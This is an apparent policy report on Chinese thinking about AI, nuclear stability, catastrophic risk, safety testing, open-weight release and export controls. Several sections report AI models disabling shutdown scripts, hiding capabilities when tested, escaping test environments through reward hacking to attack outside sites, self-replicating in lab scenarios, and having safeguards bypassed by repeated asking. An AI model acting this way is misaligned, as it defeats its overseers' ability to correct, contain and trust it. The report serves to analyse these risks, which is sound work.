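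The hypothetical collision starts as a tactical loss. It escalates to the theatre level if each command's software combines the sinking with data on aircraft, submarines and missile batteries, and classifies the other side's alert as preparation for an attack. It escalates to the strategic level if one side jams or strikes a radar that also warns of nuclear attack. Yuan calls this last danger "entanglement". Conventional and nuclear forces may share bases, weapons or command networks, so a strike on conventional forces can look like the start of a nuclear attack.

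None of these steps is automatic. A commander can decide to wait, and a lost machine gives him less reason to retaliate than a dead crew would. But because losing a machine matters less, he may have sent it somewhere he would never have risked a crew. Qi's levels describe how military systems are connected, so they are a sound basis for tracing risks but are little help in judging how likely each step is.

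### Ten survivors or one

Chinese scholars define strategic stability differently. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, one influential school treats nuclear weapons as only one of many influences on relations between states. Another defines strategic stability more narrowly, as a situation in which countries have little incentive to launch a nuclear attack or build up their arsenals. Arguments about AI and nuclear forces mostly concern the narrower meaning.

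China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on what would survive an enemy's attack. Better detection worries Chinese experts because even a small improvement can greatly reduce the surviving force. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country has 100 missile launchers. An attacker that finds and destroys 90 percent of them leaves 10 that can retaliate, while one that finds and destroys 99 percent leaves only 1.

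If an attacker destroys a share p of a country's N launchers, N × (1 − p) remain. When p is close to 1, buying more launchers is an expensive remedy. At 99 percent, the country would need 1,000 launchers to be left with 10. Missile defences could reduce the country's retaliation further, because AI can help them distinguish warheads from decoys, as Jiang (2026) points out in *What is nuclear order?*.

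An attacker who finds 99 of the 100 launchers but destroys only 90 still leaves 10. The attacker also cannot know the true success rate before trying, and even one surviving missile could destroy a city, so a cautious leader would have good reason to hold back even after finding 99 percent of the launchers.

Qi writes that the stronger side could feel tempted to disarm its opponent, while the weaker side could in theory face a "use it or lose it" choice. According to Jiang, some experts already think AI favours the attacker so heavily that a rapid strike on the leadership could paralyse all retaliation. If both governments believed this, each would have a motive to strike first in a crisis, even if they were wrong.

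### Can AI find the missiles?

*Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a June 2025 study in the Jamestown Foundation's journal China Brief, shows that Chinese experts disagree about almost every part of this threat. Many worry that American sensors and precise non-nuclear weapons could locate and destroy Chinese missiles. AI would add to the danger by sorting through the sensor data much faster than human analysts can.

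A 2021 opinion article in *PLA Daily* warned that drone swarms could get through layered air defences and attack missile launchers, command sites and warning systems. This would give the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

A 2020 article in a Chinese journal of international studies rejected much of this. It argued that drones with conventional explosives cannot easily destroy reinforced silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. It also argued that geography helps the defender, because mobile launchers can hide in mountain caves and other remote places. The point about silos seems sound, since AI can improve a drone's aim but not the force of its explosives. But a drone might still locate a launcher for a missile to destroy, so the article answers the fear of swarms better than the fear of tracking.

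Yuan mentions that a country could also conceal its mobile launchers by altering their design so that an opponent's recognition software fails to identify them, or by contaminating the software's training data. A tracking system that performed well in peacetime might then fail in the first hours of a war.

The argument about submarines is similar. The United States has 14 submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles, and China has six. Some Chinese analysts expect cheap underwater drones to watch the narrow passages that these submarines must use, then follow the submarines and perhaps attack them. China could use such drones against American submarines, but an expert at Beijing's University of International Relations noted that China has fewer missile submarines than other nuclear powers and that China's perform worse. The drones could therefore harm China more than they help it.

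Sceptics reply that no country could deploy enough drones to cover the ocean. Guarding the passages would take fewer, but the drones would still have to keep up with a submarine after it reached open water. The PLA's complaints about weak underwater sensors also suggest that it has not solved the problem. The disagreement is mostly about engineering, and trials at sea could settle much of it, but any navy that ran them would keep the results secret.

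Fear of American progress in AI has consequences even while the technology remains unproven. China Brief cites analysts who argue that AI in American nuclear command threatens China's ability to retaliate, so China will make its missiles more mobile and better at penetrating defences. American planners are likely to treat those improvements as a new threat, which would extend the competition Qi describes to nuclear weapons.

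### Attacks through the network

A cyberattack could threaten a nuclear force without destroying any missiles. Chinese analysts quoted by China Brief expect AI to find weaknesses in a network, exploit them and rewrite malicious code to avoid detection. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology think such an attack could "paralyze" nuclear systems so quickly that leaders would feel pressure to use their weapons. They would have little time to find out who was responsible. The pressure would be greatest in a country that plans to launch on warning, firing its missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before the first warhead lands.

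A terrorist group or a third country could break into a nuclear network, hoping that two nuclear powers would blame each other. An intruder might also have a limited purpose, such as spying, but the victim could mistake the intrusion for the first stage of an attack.

Chinese writers base these fears partly on real events, such as American efforts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme by cyberattack under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the country's national time service since 2022. Jiang also cites a report by the American developer Anthropic on attacks by AI agents, and concludes that traditional defences are completely inadequate against them. These cases show that states attack sensitive networks and that AI is now used in some intrusions. None of them shows an AI-enabled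 attack disabling a major power's nuclear command, and Jiang's "completely inadequate" is too strong because the defences of such systems are secret.

Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before an intruder does. Some Chinese analysts expect each side to keep finding flaws in the other's nuclear systems while repairing those in its own. Others recommend backup networks and layouts that are harder for outsiders to map. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI, but they would not show a leader in a crisis whether an intruder was still inside the network.

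### Early warning and the false alarm

The US Department of Defense believes that China is building the means to launch on warning. Richter and Tom (2026) examine how this could affect the risk of accidents in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. China now has large radar stations and infrared satellites that can detect incoming missiles. Launching because of a false alarm would break China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, although launching in response to a real attack would not.

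The United States tries to prevent this mistake with a rule called "dual phenomenology". Two different kinds of sensor, normally a satellite and a radar, must each detect the attack before the country retaliates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that the two fail independently. Both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. But if each sensor detects 95 percent of real attacks, the two together will confirm only about 90 percent, so the country will miss about twice as many as it would with one sensor.

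A country with a small arsenal may not want to accept that drawback. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. Unlike American military analysts, the Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack. Richter and Tom also note that the PLA praised the head of a missile research office for removing security measures that slowed command.

Chinese engineers seem to favour a technical solution. Several groups linked to the PLA have worked on "fusion", in which software combines data from different sensors and gives a single answer. This can correct one sensor's errors and keep the system working if another fails. But it may also hide the information that the American rule is meant to preserve. An officer who sees a single high-confidence answer may not know whether two sensors agreed or whether one faulty sensor outweighed the other.

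Richter and Tom infer that China is probably not prioritizing a strict two-sensor rule, but they admit that outsiders can't be very confident of this. The military is less willing to publish its launch procedures than engineers are to publish papers about algorithms. China could fuse its data for speed and still require officers to check each sensor separately before reporting to the leadership.

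False alarms are the best-documented danger in this debate. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, describe how a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence on 26 September 1983, and how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. An expert writing in *PLA Daily* in 2021 used this case and another false alarm from 1980 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at CISS, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom take this as indirect criticism of China's posture, though Zhou's stated target was American policy.

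The Soviet system was not AI in the modern sense. Its failure shows that a machine can give a wrong answer with high confidence, but not how often a modern model would do so. Some Chinese experts expect AI to reduce the danger by screening the data, separating real warnings from false ones and giving leaders more time. Others answer that the lack of good training data is especially serious in the nuclear field, and that an enemy could plant a fake recording of senior leaders for another country's intelligence service to find. Neither side can prove its case from experience, because no one can test a warning system on a real nuclear attack.

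### Could AI also prevent a war?

Several Chinese scholars think AI could make nuclear crises less dangerous. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes a 2018 CISS report that argued better reconnaissance would give leaders credible information when they could not guess each other's intentions. The report also argued that countries could partly remedy the instability caused by AI, for instance by strengthening their missile silos so that more would survive an attack. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University added that AI could make early warning more reliable and help countries check compliance with arms control agreements.

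The main counter-argument to the fears about escalation is that better sensing can calm a crisis, and it is partly convincing. A leader who can see from satellite images that the enemy's bombers are still on the ground has less reason to panic. But the same satellites can also be used to search for mobile launchers. In *What is nuclear order?*, Jiang accepts both points, saying that AI can reduce miscalculation but can also make states with small, hidden arsenals fear a disarming strike. Better sensing is most likely to calm a crisis when it reveals preparations for an attack but leaves the other side's means of retaliation hidden. No sensor is certain to work this way, and an opponent cannot check how the sensor's owner uses the images.

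Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, concludes that a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic and that both countries should consider the possible benefits. He suggests dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, so that experts can identify the risks at each step and agree on red lines. Sun doesn't say which uses he would allow, and a rule suited to intelligence analysis would be much too loose for missile launchers with greater autonomy. Chinese writers translated in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) list both among a wide range of possibilities, which also includes decision support.

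In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden stated that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement does not cover most of these steps. Qi explains that AI will be part of many connected systems that collect, sort and present information, rather than simply taking over "the button". A president might make the final decision alone and still depend on software for every fact behind it.

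Jiang argues that machines should not decide, citing a King's College London simulation in which advanced AI models chose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of crises. The result is a reason not to let today's language models choose whether to launch. But the models were playing a game in which nobody could die, so the figure doesn't show how often a human leader advised by AI would do the same. It is even less relevant to software that only screens radar data.

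According to Yuan, Chinese experts are generally confident that strategic stability can survive these changes. The uses of AI in nuclear forces are still limited, and nuclear powers protect their missiles by hardening, hiding and duplicating them. Yuan also finds that Chinese analysts still have fairly low trust in AI and want people to keep the central role. But public evidence about what China has built is scarce, so outsiders cannot check whether its forces follow this advice.

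Jiang reports that some Chinese experts believe a no-first-use policy simplifies nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and relieves time pressure. That is true for a government that trusts enough of its hidden missiles to survive an attack, because it can wait to see whether an alarm is real. A government that loses this trust has a reason to launch on warning. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that the fear of falling behind in AI could push a nuclear power in that direction. China's November 2025 white paper leaves room for either course. Saalman notes that it repeats the promise not to use nuclear weapons first but also lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is building.

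## How seriously do Chinese institutions take loss of control and other catastrophic risks?

On 24 November 2025, three days before the government's white paper on arms control, CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety. CAICT accepts that an AGI might escape human control and that the harm would be very severe, but it gives the problem "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT reached this result by rating each risk on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the underlying technology is.

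| Priority | Example | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Harms that already appear in current systems; CAICT gives no specific case | High | High | In use now |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low |
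| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats of narrow reach | Limited | Not stated | Low |

CAICT's ranking of risks would change if it multiplied severity by likelihood, as an insurer does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot leak would do 1 unit of harm and has a 90 percent chance of happening this year, while loss of control would do 1 million units and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected harm is then 0.9 units for the leak and 100 for loss of control. CAICT's third variable, technological maturity, lowers the ranking of loss of control. But AGI is unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so marking it down for both low likelihood and immaturity comes close to counting one fact twice.

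The ranking can reasonably be defended as a list of what regulators should work on, since they can inspect a leaking chatbot today but AGI does not yet exist. CAICT also asks for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. This approach is sound if there are warning signs before the danger arrives, and if CAICT changes the ranking when the evidence changes.

CAICT's report gives weak evidence for these distant risks. Its example of emerging self-awareness is AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language, which two programs could do without being self-aware. According to ChinAI, the report also describes a chess game that DeepSeek's model won by persuading ChatGPT that the rules had changed. The report does not discuss AI and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those risks.

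### Stronger warnings from other experts

Li Yan directs the institute for technology and cyber security at the think tank CICIR. In a 2025 interview summarized by AI Safety in China, she warned that people could lose control of advanced systems that learn by themselves, and noted that the UN Secretary-General had compared this danger to pandemics. She also warned that uncertainty about technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other and slide into a confrontation they could not stop.

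The interview's warning about loss of control is a poor argument against the United States, because Chinese systems could escape control too. This is a reason to doubt that the warning is propaganda, even though much of the interview attacks American policy, including what Li calls Washington's "tech war" view of China's rise.

In November 2025, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts warned in a report for the World Internet Conference that advanced AI threatens strategic stability, international security "and even human survival". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The experts want countries to agree in advance on emergency steps, such as suspending a risky experiment or withdrawing a model. The Cyberspace Administration of China organizes the conference, but the official summaries of its main sessions barely mention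 AI, so the experts had apparently not yet persuaded the politicians.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a legal "safety valve". It would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of an AI technology that threatened human survival. The State Council could use this power only under strict criteria. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans have been vaguer.

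### The standards committee's new evidence

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, ten months after CAICT's report. The internet regulator guided the work, and the release came at the opening of a national cybersecurity week (TMTPost, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Sheehan and Singer had already found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

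By September 2026, TC260 was citing incidents of unexpected behaviour by AI models. A box in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that detected they were being tested and hid their capabilities. In the most serious case, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of the test environment and into real external systems. That description fits an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. TC260 attributes the examples to industry reports and does not name the companies.

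In the preface, TC260 describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve AI and so speed up its development. It urges people to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what they can foresee and control.

These incidents should make loss of control a higher priority under CAICT's own variables, because some of the behaviour has now happened. But an agent that cheats on a test is a much smaller problem than an AGI that nobody can stop. TC260 takes the nearer problem more seriously. It calls loss of control over agents a "prominent" risk, but says only that AI more generally might escape human control.

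In the framework, TC260 also weighs safety against other goals. It makes innovation the "first priority" and includes foreign export controls among the risks to AI, since an embargo could cut off chips and software. The framework is guidance from a standards committee, not a regulation. TC260's more practical guide to AI emergencies, from September 2025, sorts incidents into four severity levels and sets out when companies should alert regulators. The guide's example of the worst level is mass misinformation that threatens national security, and the guide does not mention loss of control.

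Xi's statements carry more authority than any of these texts. In July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), he urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and, in the same speech, warned about how fast AI is advancing. TC260 in September and the commerce ministry in October both called, in identical wording, for strengthening the safety baseline, preventing misuse and abuse, and making sure that AI always remains under human control. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone above the two agencies had probably approved the wording. The call for human control of AI therefore comes from the Chinese government as well as from scholars, though the wording doesn't specify what a company must do to comply.

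### What worries the head of state security

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own list of AI risks in the regulator's magazine on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released its framework. His list begins with the political risk that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He calls this a direct threat to the country's political, institutional and ideological security.

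Chen next warns of cyberattacks, naming two American models with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen does not allege that anyone has used either against China. Chen also expects foreign intelligence agencies to use AI to collect state and trade secrets, and fears that leading countries will use their advantage to monopolize standards and restrict technology.

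Chen writes that in war, whoever perceives, judges and strikes more accurately with algorithms will take the initiative, as quoted in Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte que la IA*. Mint reports that his example is the American and Israeli war with Iran.

In all these cases, the AI does what a hostile user wants. Press accounts do not list loss of control among Chen's main concerns, although CICIR, an affiliate of his ministry, had warned about it the year before. He proposes a national system for preventing and controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He does not propose slowing AI development. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

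Chinese officials dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering" in the same weeks. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" would make it harder for countries to cooperate on regulating AI. The Party-run Global Times called Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal to contain Chinese AI an "unrealistic delusion".

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Amodei had combined his warnings with support for chip restrictions and a wider American lead, so the ministry was responding to a policy aimed at China as well as a claim about danger. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Chen's article supports this reading, since he sees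 foreign AI as the threat and Chinese AI as part of the defence.

But part of what Chen and the foreign ministry share is a focus on American motives rather than on the substance of the warnings. The American companies were warning that their own systems were becoming hard to control, and TC260 accepted reports of that kind as evidence in a framework it published that same week. Calling the warnings fearmongering is hard to reconcile with relying on the incidents behind them. The most likely explanation is that diplomats deal with American motives while technical bodies deal with the facts.

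### What Chinese institutions test

CAICT's testing has moved away from the risks it describes as most severe. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for power-seeking and hostility to humanity. According to ChinAI, the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination (invented facts). CAICT acknowledges that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with China's laws, policies and values.

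It has put more work into cyberattack risks. For its 2025 report, it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced methods to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. These figures do not measure how far the code would get against a well-defended network.

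Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested something closer to loss of control by putting 21 language models in situations where an agent might decide to copy itself. In one scenario, a surge in demand threatened to overload the system. In the other, someone was cutting the agent's computing resources. The researchers checked whether the agent recognized a problem, formed the intention to copy itself, succeeded, and confirmed that the copy had solved the problem. More than half of the models showed a tendency to "uncontrolled self-replication". The scenarios were designed to make copying attractive, so the result provides little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. But it suggests that developers cannot rely on a model not to copy itself when it has the option.

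In another experiment, in 2025, the same laboratory and its partners tested seven frontier models on realistic hacking tasks. None could get past real defences such as a web application firewall, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. That conclusion now looks out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reported the following summer that their models had attacked outside websites.

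Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform evaluates models independently of the companies that make them. Concordia's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported on 29 May that the platform's results for the first quarter of 2026 showed safeguards against misuse improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 12 August Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

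More capable models could produce such a rise even if their safeguards stayed the same. A change in measurement could also contribute, because Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, between the two announcements. The headline results also do not separate Chinese models from American ones. They are a good reason to study loss of control more closely, but they cannot show whether Chinese developers are more careless than their rivals.

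The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an outside evaluation of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 that found the model only months behind leading American ones in ability but far behind in safety. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards simply by asking again. In another test by the British institute, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, broke out of its testing environment, though it did not attack other companies' websites.

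Chinese developers disclose less. Alex Colville of ASPI read their technical papers for *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* and found accounts of agents that exploited network access they already had or crashed internal systems, but none of an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so the lack of reported breakouts is weak evidence that Chinese agents behave better. American law does not generally require public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish.

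Some companies are doing more safety work. Concordia reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has created a new safety department, and Alibaba's researchers have studied reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. They concluded that developers cannot simply patch it, because it results from training a model for a long time on an imperfect goal. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause of the Hugging Face attack.

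### Why Beijing tolerates open-weight release

Releasing a model's weights speeds its application. Companies can run the model on their own computers, adapt it to their needs and avoid paying the developer for each use. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for an American congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March 2026 other developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family.

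Open release has commercial and political benefits too. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that export controls leave Chinese companies short of chips, so they struggle to serve customers while training their next models. Open release lets users run the models on their own computers. It also wins goodwill abroad and puts pressure on American companies that charge high prices for closed models.

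The same features help attackers, because a developer cannot take back an open model once someone has downloaded it. TC260 says that users can weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair every copy at once. It also criticizes closed models, because outsiders cannot audit their safety rules. Xiao Xi of Jilin University warns that people could strip a model of its safeguards and use it to obtain or reconstruct dangerous organisms.

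CAICT cites KawaiiGPT, a black-market hacking tool that spread on the software site GitHub and takes less than five minutes to install. ChinAI contrasts this with an analysis that found such tools technically unimpressive. Stronger evidence came in October 2026, when researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organizations in 14 countries.

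Several Chinese specialists who support lighter regulation of open-source models want exceptions for the most powerful ones. In a *Science* article, a group that included Zhou Hui and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek praised China's exemption of open-source models from parts of its regulation. But they also saw possible "extreme risks" from misuse and recommended "a more cautious approach" at the frontier. The proposal carries some weight because company employees joined in making it, though the burden would fall on their firms.

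Xi's endorsement leaves it unclear whether Beijing will keep supporting open models. Colville notes that Xi used the slogan "open source and openness", which appears in China's 2017 AI plan and seems to cover many kinds of sharing. Still, Alibaba announced within days that its next Qwen model would be open, after keeping the previous one closed. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the government may sort models into tiers. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could completely reverse Beijing's position, and that the authorities would then close up rather than share what had happened.

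### What the October 2026 export controls changed

On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports and require a licence for others. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* set out the main AI items.

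| Proposed treatment | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI that writes and adapts malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems; models trained on the most sensitive "core data"; advanced agents for highly sensitive settings |
| Licence | The core technology of frontier models, including weights and source code; AI that finds software vulnerabilities; certain chip designs and computing clusters |
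| Outside the controls | Technology already in the public domain; access to a covered model through an app or online service |

A model counts as frontier if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or ranks in the top ten of a recognized leaderboard. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, qualifies. But etnet's *中國商務部* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promises "automatic licensing" for companies that open-source AI technology, with approval more or less on filing. Open release would remain normal practice, and Concordia told its readers that the controls did not mean the end of open weights.

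As of 20 November, only the registration requirement was in force, and the rest of the rules were still in draft. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any listed technology in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions and suggests that Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license.

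The draft affected companies sooner. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, by November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. The draft gives companies a reason to remove hacking skills before release, since an automatic licence would presumably not help a model in the banned class. But the draft was not the only influence. Z.AI had already reviewed GLM-5.3 and alerted organizations to weaknesses in their systems before releasing the model's weights in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon have cyber and biological abilities that could do real harm.

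The government gives safety as its reason for the draft export controls, and part of the draft fits that reason. Colville lists escape from a testing environment and self-replication, both textbook signs of loss of control, among the abilities that would put a model in the banned class. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of certain technology for modifying pathogens. Other items, such as solar panel production, are unrelated to catastrophic risk. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), sees the draft as China protecting industries where it has a growing edge.

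An export ban also leaves a large gap, because it would stop a company from sending a self-replicating model abroad but not from building one in Shanghai. The controls therefore do much more to limit the spread of dangerous abilities than to prevent an accident at home. Zhou Hui has proposed a power to suspend development, which would cover that case. His proposal implies that no Chinese law yet expressly grants this power. In early November 2026, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised faster work on safety standards that would build security into development.

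### One problem or two?

Whether Chinese authors connect frontier-model risk with military AI depends largely on their profession. Technical bodies tend to treat the two separately. Concordia's early survey of AI safety in China left out autonomous weapons, and CAICT's 2025 report does not discuss nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Military writers mostly ask whether a model will give a commander good advice.

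Diplomats and international relations scholars are more likely to discuss military AI together with other AI risks. In an address to the UN Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu discussed both lethal autonomous weapons and terrorist misuse of AI, and asked that AI remain under human control at all times. The World Internet Conference report covers both missiles and superintelligence. The 2026 collection from Tsinghua's CISS covers military AI and other AI dangers, though in separate chapters by different authors.

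Chen groups propaganda, hacking, espionage and battle together because an enemy could use AI for all of them. On this view, the natural response to a dangerous American model is a better Chinese one. That response doesn't follow from Li Yan's pairing of an AI system escaping control with a war started by mistake, because neither would leave China better off.

The strongest reason to treat loss of control and misjudgement as one problem is in TC260's section on cybersecurity. It describes an agent that has a legitimate task, decides by itself that an attack would help, and breaks into another system without warning. If that system belonged to a foreign military, the military would see an intrusion from China and have to guess whether anyone had ordered it. Li mentions both dangers but lists them as separate risks. The experts at the World Internet Conference proposed shared early warning across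 borders, which would at least give the government whose agent had escaped a way to alert the other side before it retaliated.

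## What is the case for staying close to the frontier while applying AI across industry?

Several Chinese scholars argue that China can succeed in AI without owning the world's best model. They want Chinese developers to stay close behind the American leaders while factories, hospitals and government offices put AI to work. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Competition in AI has no single finish line at which one country wins for good.
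2. A country's gain from AI depends on how widely it uses the technology as well as on how capable its best models are.
3. China is stronger at scaling up a technology than at inventing it.
4. A small lag behind the leader is tolerable, but a large one is not.
5. Therefore, China should keep the frontier gap narrow and apply AI widely.

Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, makes nearly the whole argument in an essay published in Chinese in September 2025 and translated by the newsletter Sinification as *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*. Huang writes that the United States wants to win, but that for China "not losing" would already be a win in substance. He wants China to keep pace with each new generation of technology without trying to match or overtake the Americans in every field. Other writers defend parts of the argument, often for different reasons,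 and some reject Huang's advice on where the money should go.

### Is there a finish line?

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, most directly rejects the idea that the AI race has a finish line. In Guancha.cn's August 2026 interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, she warned against treating the race as one contest that is "settled once and for all". She agrees with the American scholar Gary Marcus that the lead in large models may change hands repeatedly, but she does not accept that cooperation could replace competition. Models spread easily, she says, while chips, computing power and military applications remain scarce.

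Di Dongsheng of Renmin University in Beijing suspects that AI will keep approaching but not reach the "singularity," the moment when it matches or surpasses the best experts in every field and begins to speed up its own evolution. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American pursuit of this goal to a Daoist seeking immortality. He expects AI speculation to reach a frenzy sometime between 2026 and 2030, and the bubble to burst afterward. He supports this forecast mainly by comparison with the dot-com crash of 2001, which is evidence about share prices but not about what AI can learn to do.

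Huang is less consistent. He describes the current contest as a "stalemate" and expects a long tug-of-war over performance, cost and applications. But he also writes that the winner may determine the "underlying operational logic" of the world's future, and that whoever gains the strategic lead first may set the rules. If so, finishing a close second would be much worse than he suggests.

The premise is most likely to fail if AI speeds up AI research. A country with slightly better models could then use them to build the next generation sooner, so a lead of a few months would grow instead of shrinking. China's cybersecurity standards committee wrote in September 2026 that AI was already showing signs of speeding up AI research. Huang, writing a year earlier, does not discuss the possibility that a lead could grow this way.

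### Peak ability and wide use

Cai thinks the contest is moving from "scarcity" to "diffusion". Countries still compete over how capable their best models are, but now also over how fast those capabilities spread, how many people use them and how far their ecosystems of developers and products reach. Huang makes the same point about customers, writing that once AI leaves the laboratory, the decisive question is whose technology is "most usable, cheap and reliable".

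*The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, tells readers to look beyond "momentary technological leads". According to Caixin's AI-generated digest, the author is Luo Zhiheng, chief economist of Yuekai Securities, and he expects long-term success to depend on turning AI into lasting growth and higher industrial productivity.

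Di compares the Chinese approach to a skilled craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs. He says companies build AI for mines, ports, hospitals and construction sites, and earn money from customers instead of telling stories to investors. His main example is MegaRobo Technologies, which automates experiments and production for drug, semiconductor and energy companies. He was especially impressed by a café in its factory, where two robotic arms can make a thousand drinks a day. The company had invited him and chose what to show him, and a few successes are weak evidence of how the average Chinese firm uses AI.

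In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Lu Chuanying favours wide use of AI because nobody knows which technical route leads to AGI, when it will arrive or what it will do to society. Even leading scientists disagree about whether large models can get there. The American path concentrates money and computing power in a few companies, which makes breakthroughs more likely in the short run but leaves little room to change course if their method stalls. The Chinese path is to build general AI capability into the whole economy. The state provides computing networks, data and places to test the technology, and leaves several technical routes open.

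Lu concedes that this path makes coordination harder and that nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come. It may also offer less protection than it appears to, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all build large language models and would suffer too if that method reached its limit. Lu defends pursuing several approaches but does not say that China can safely fall behind.

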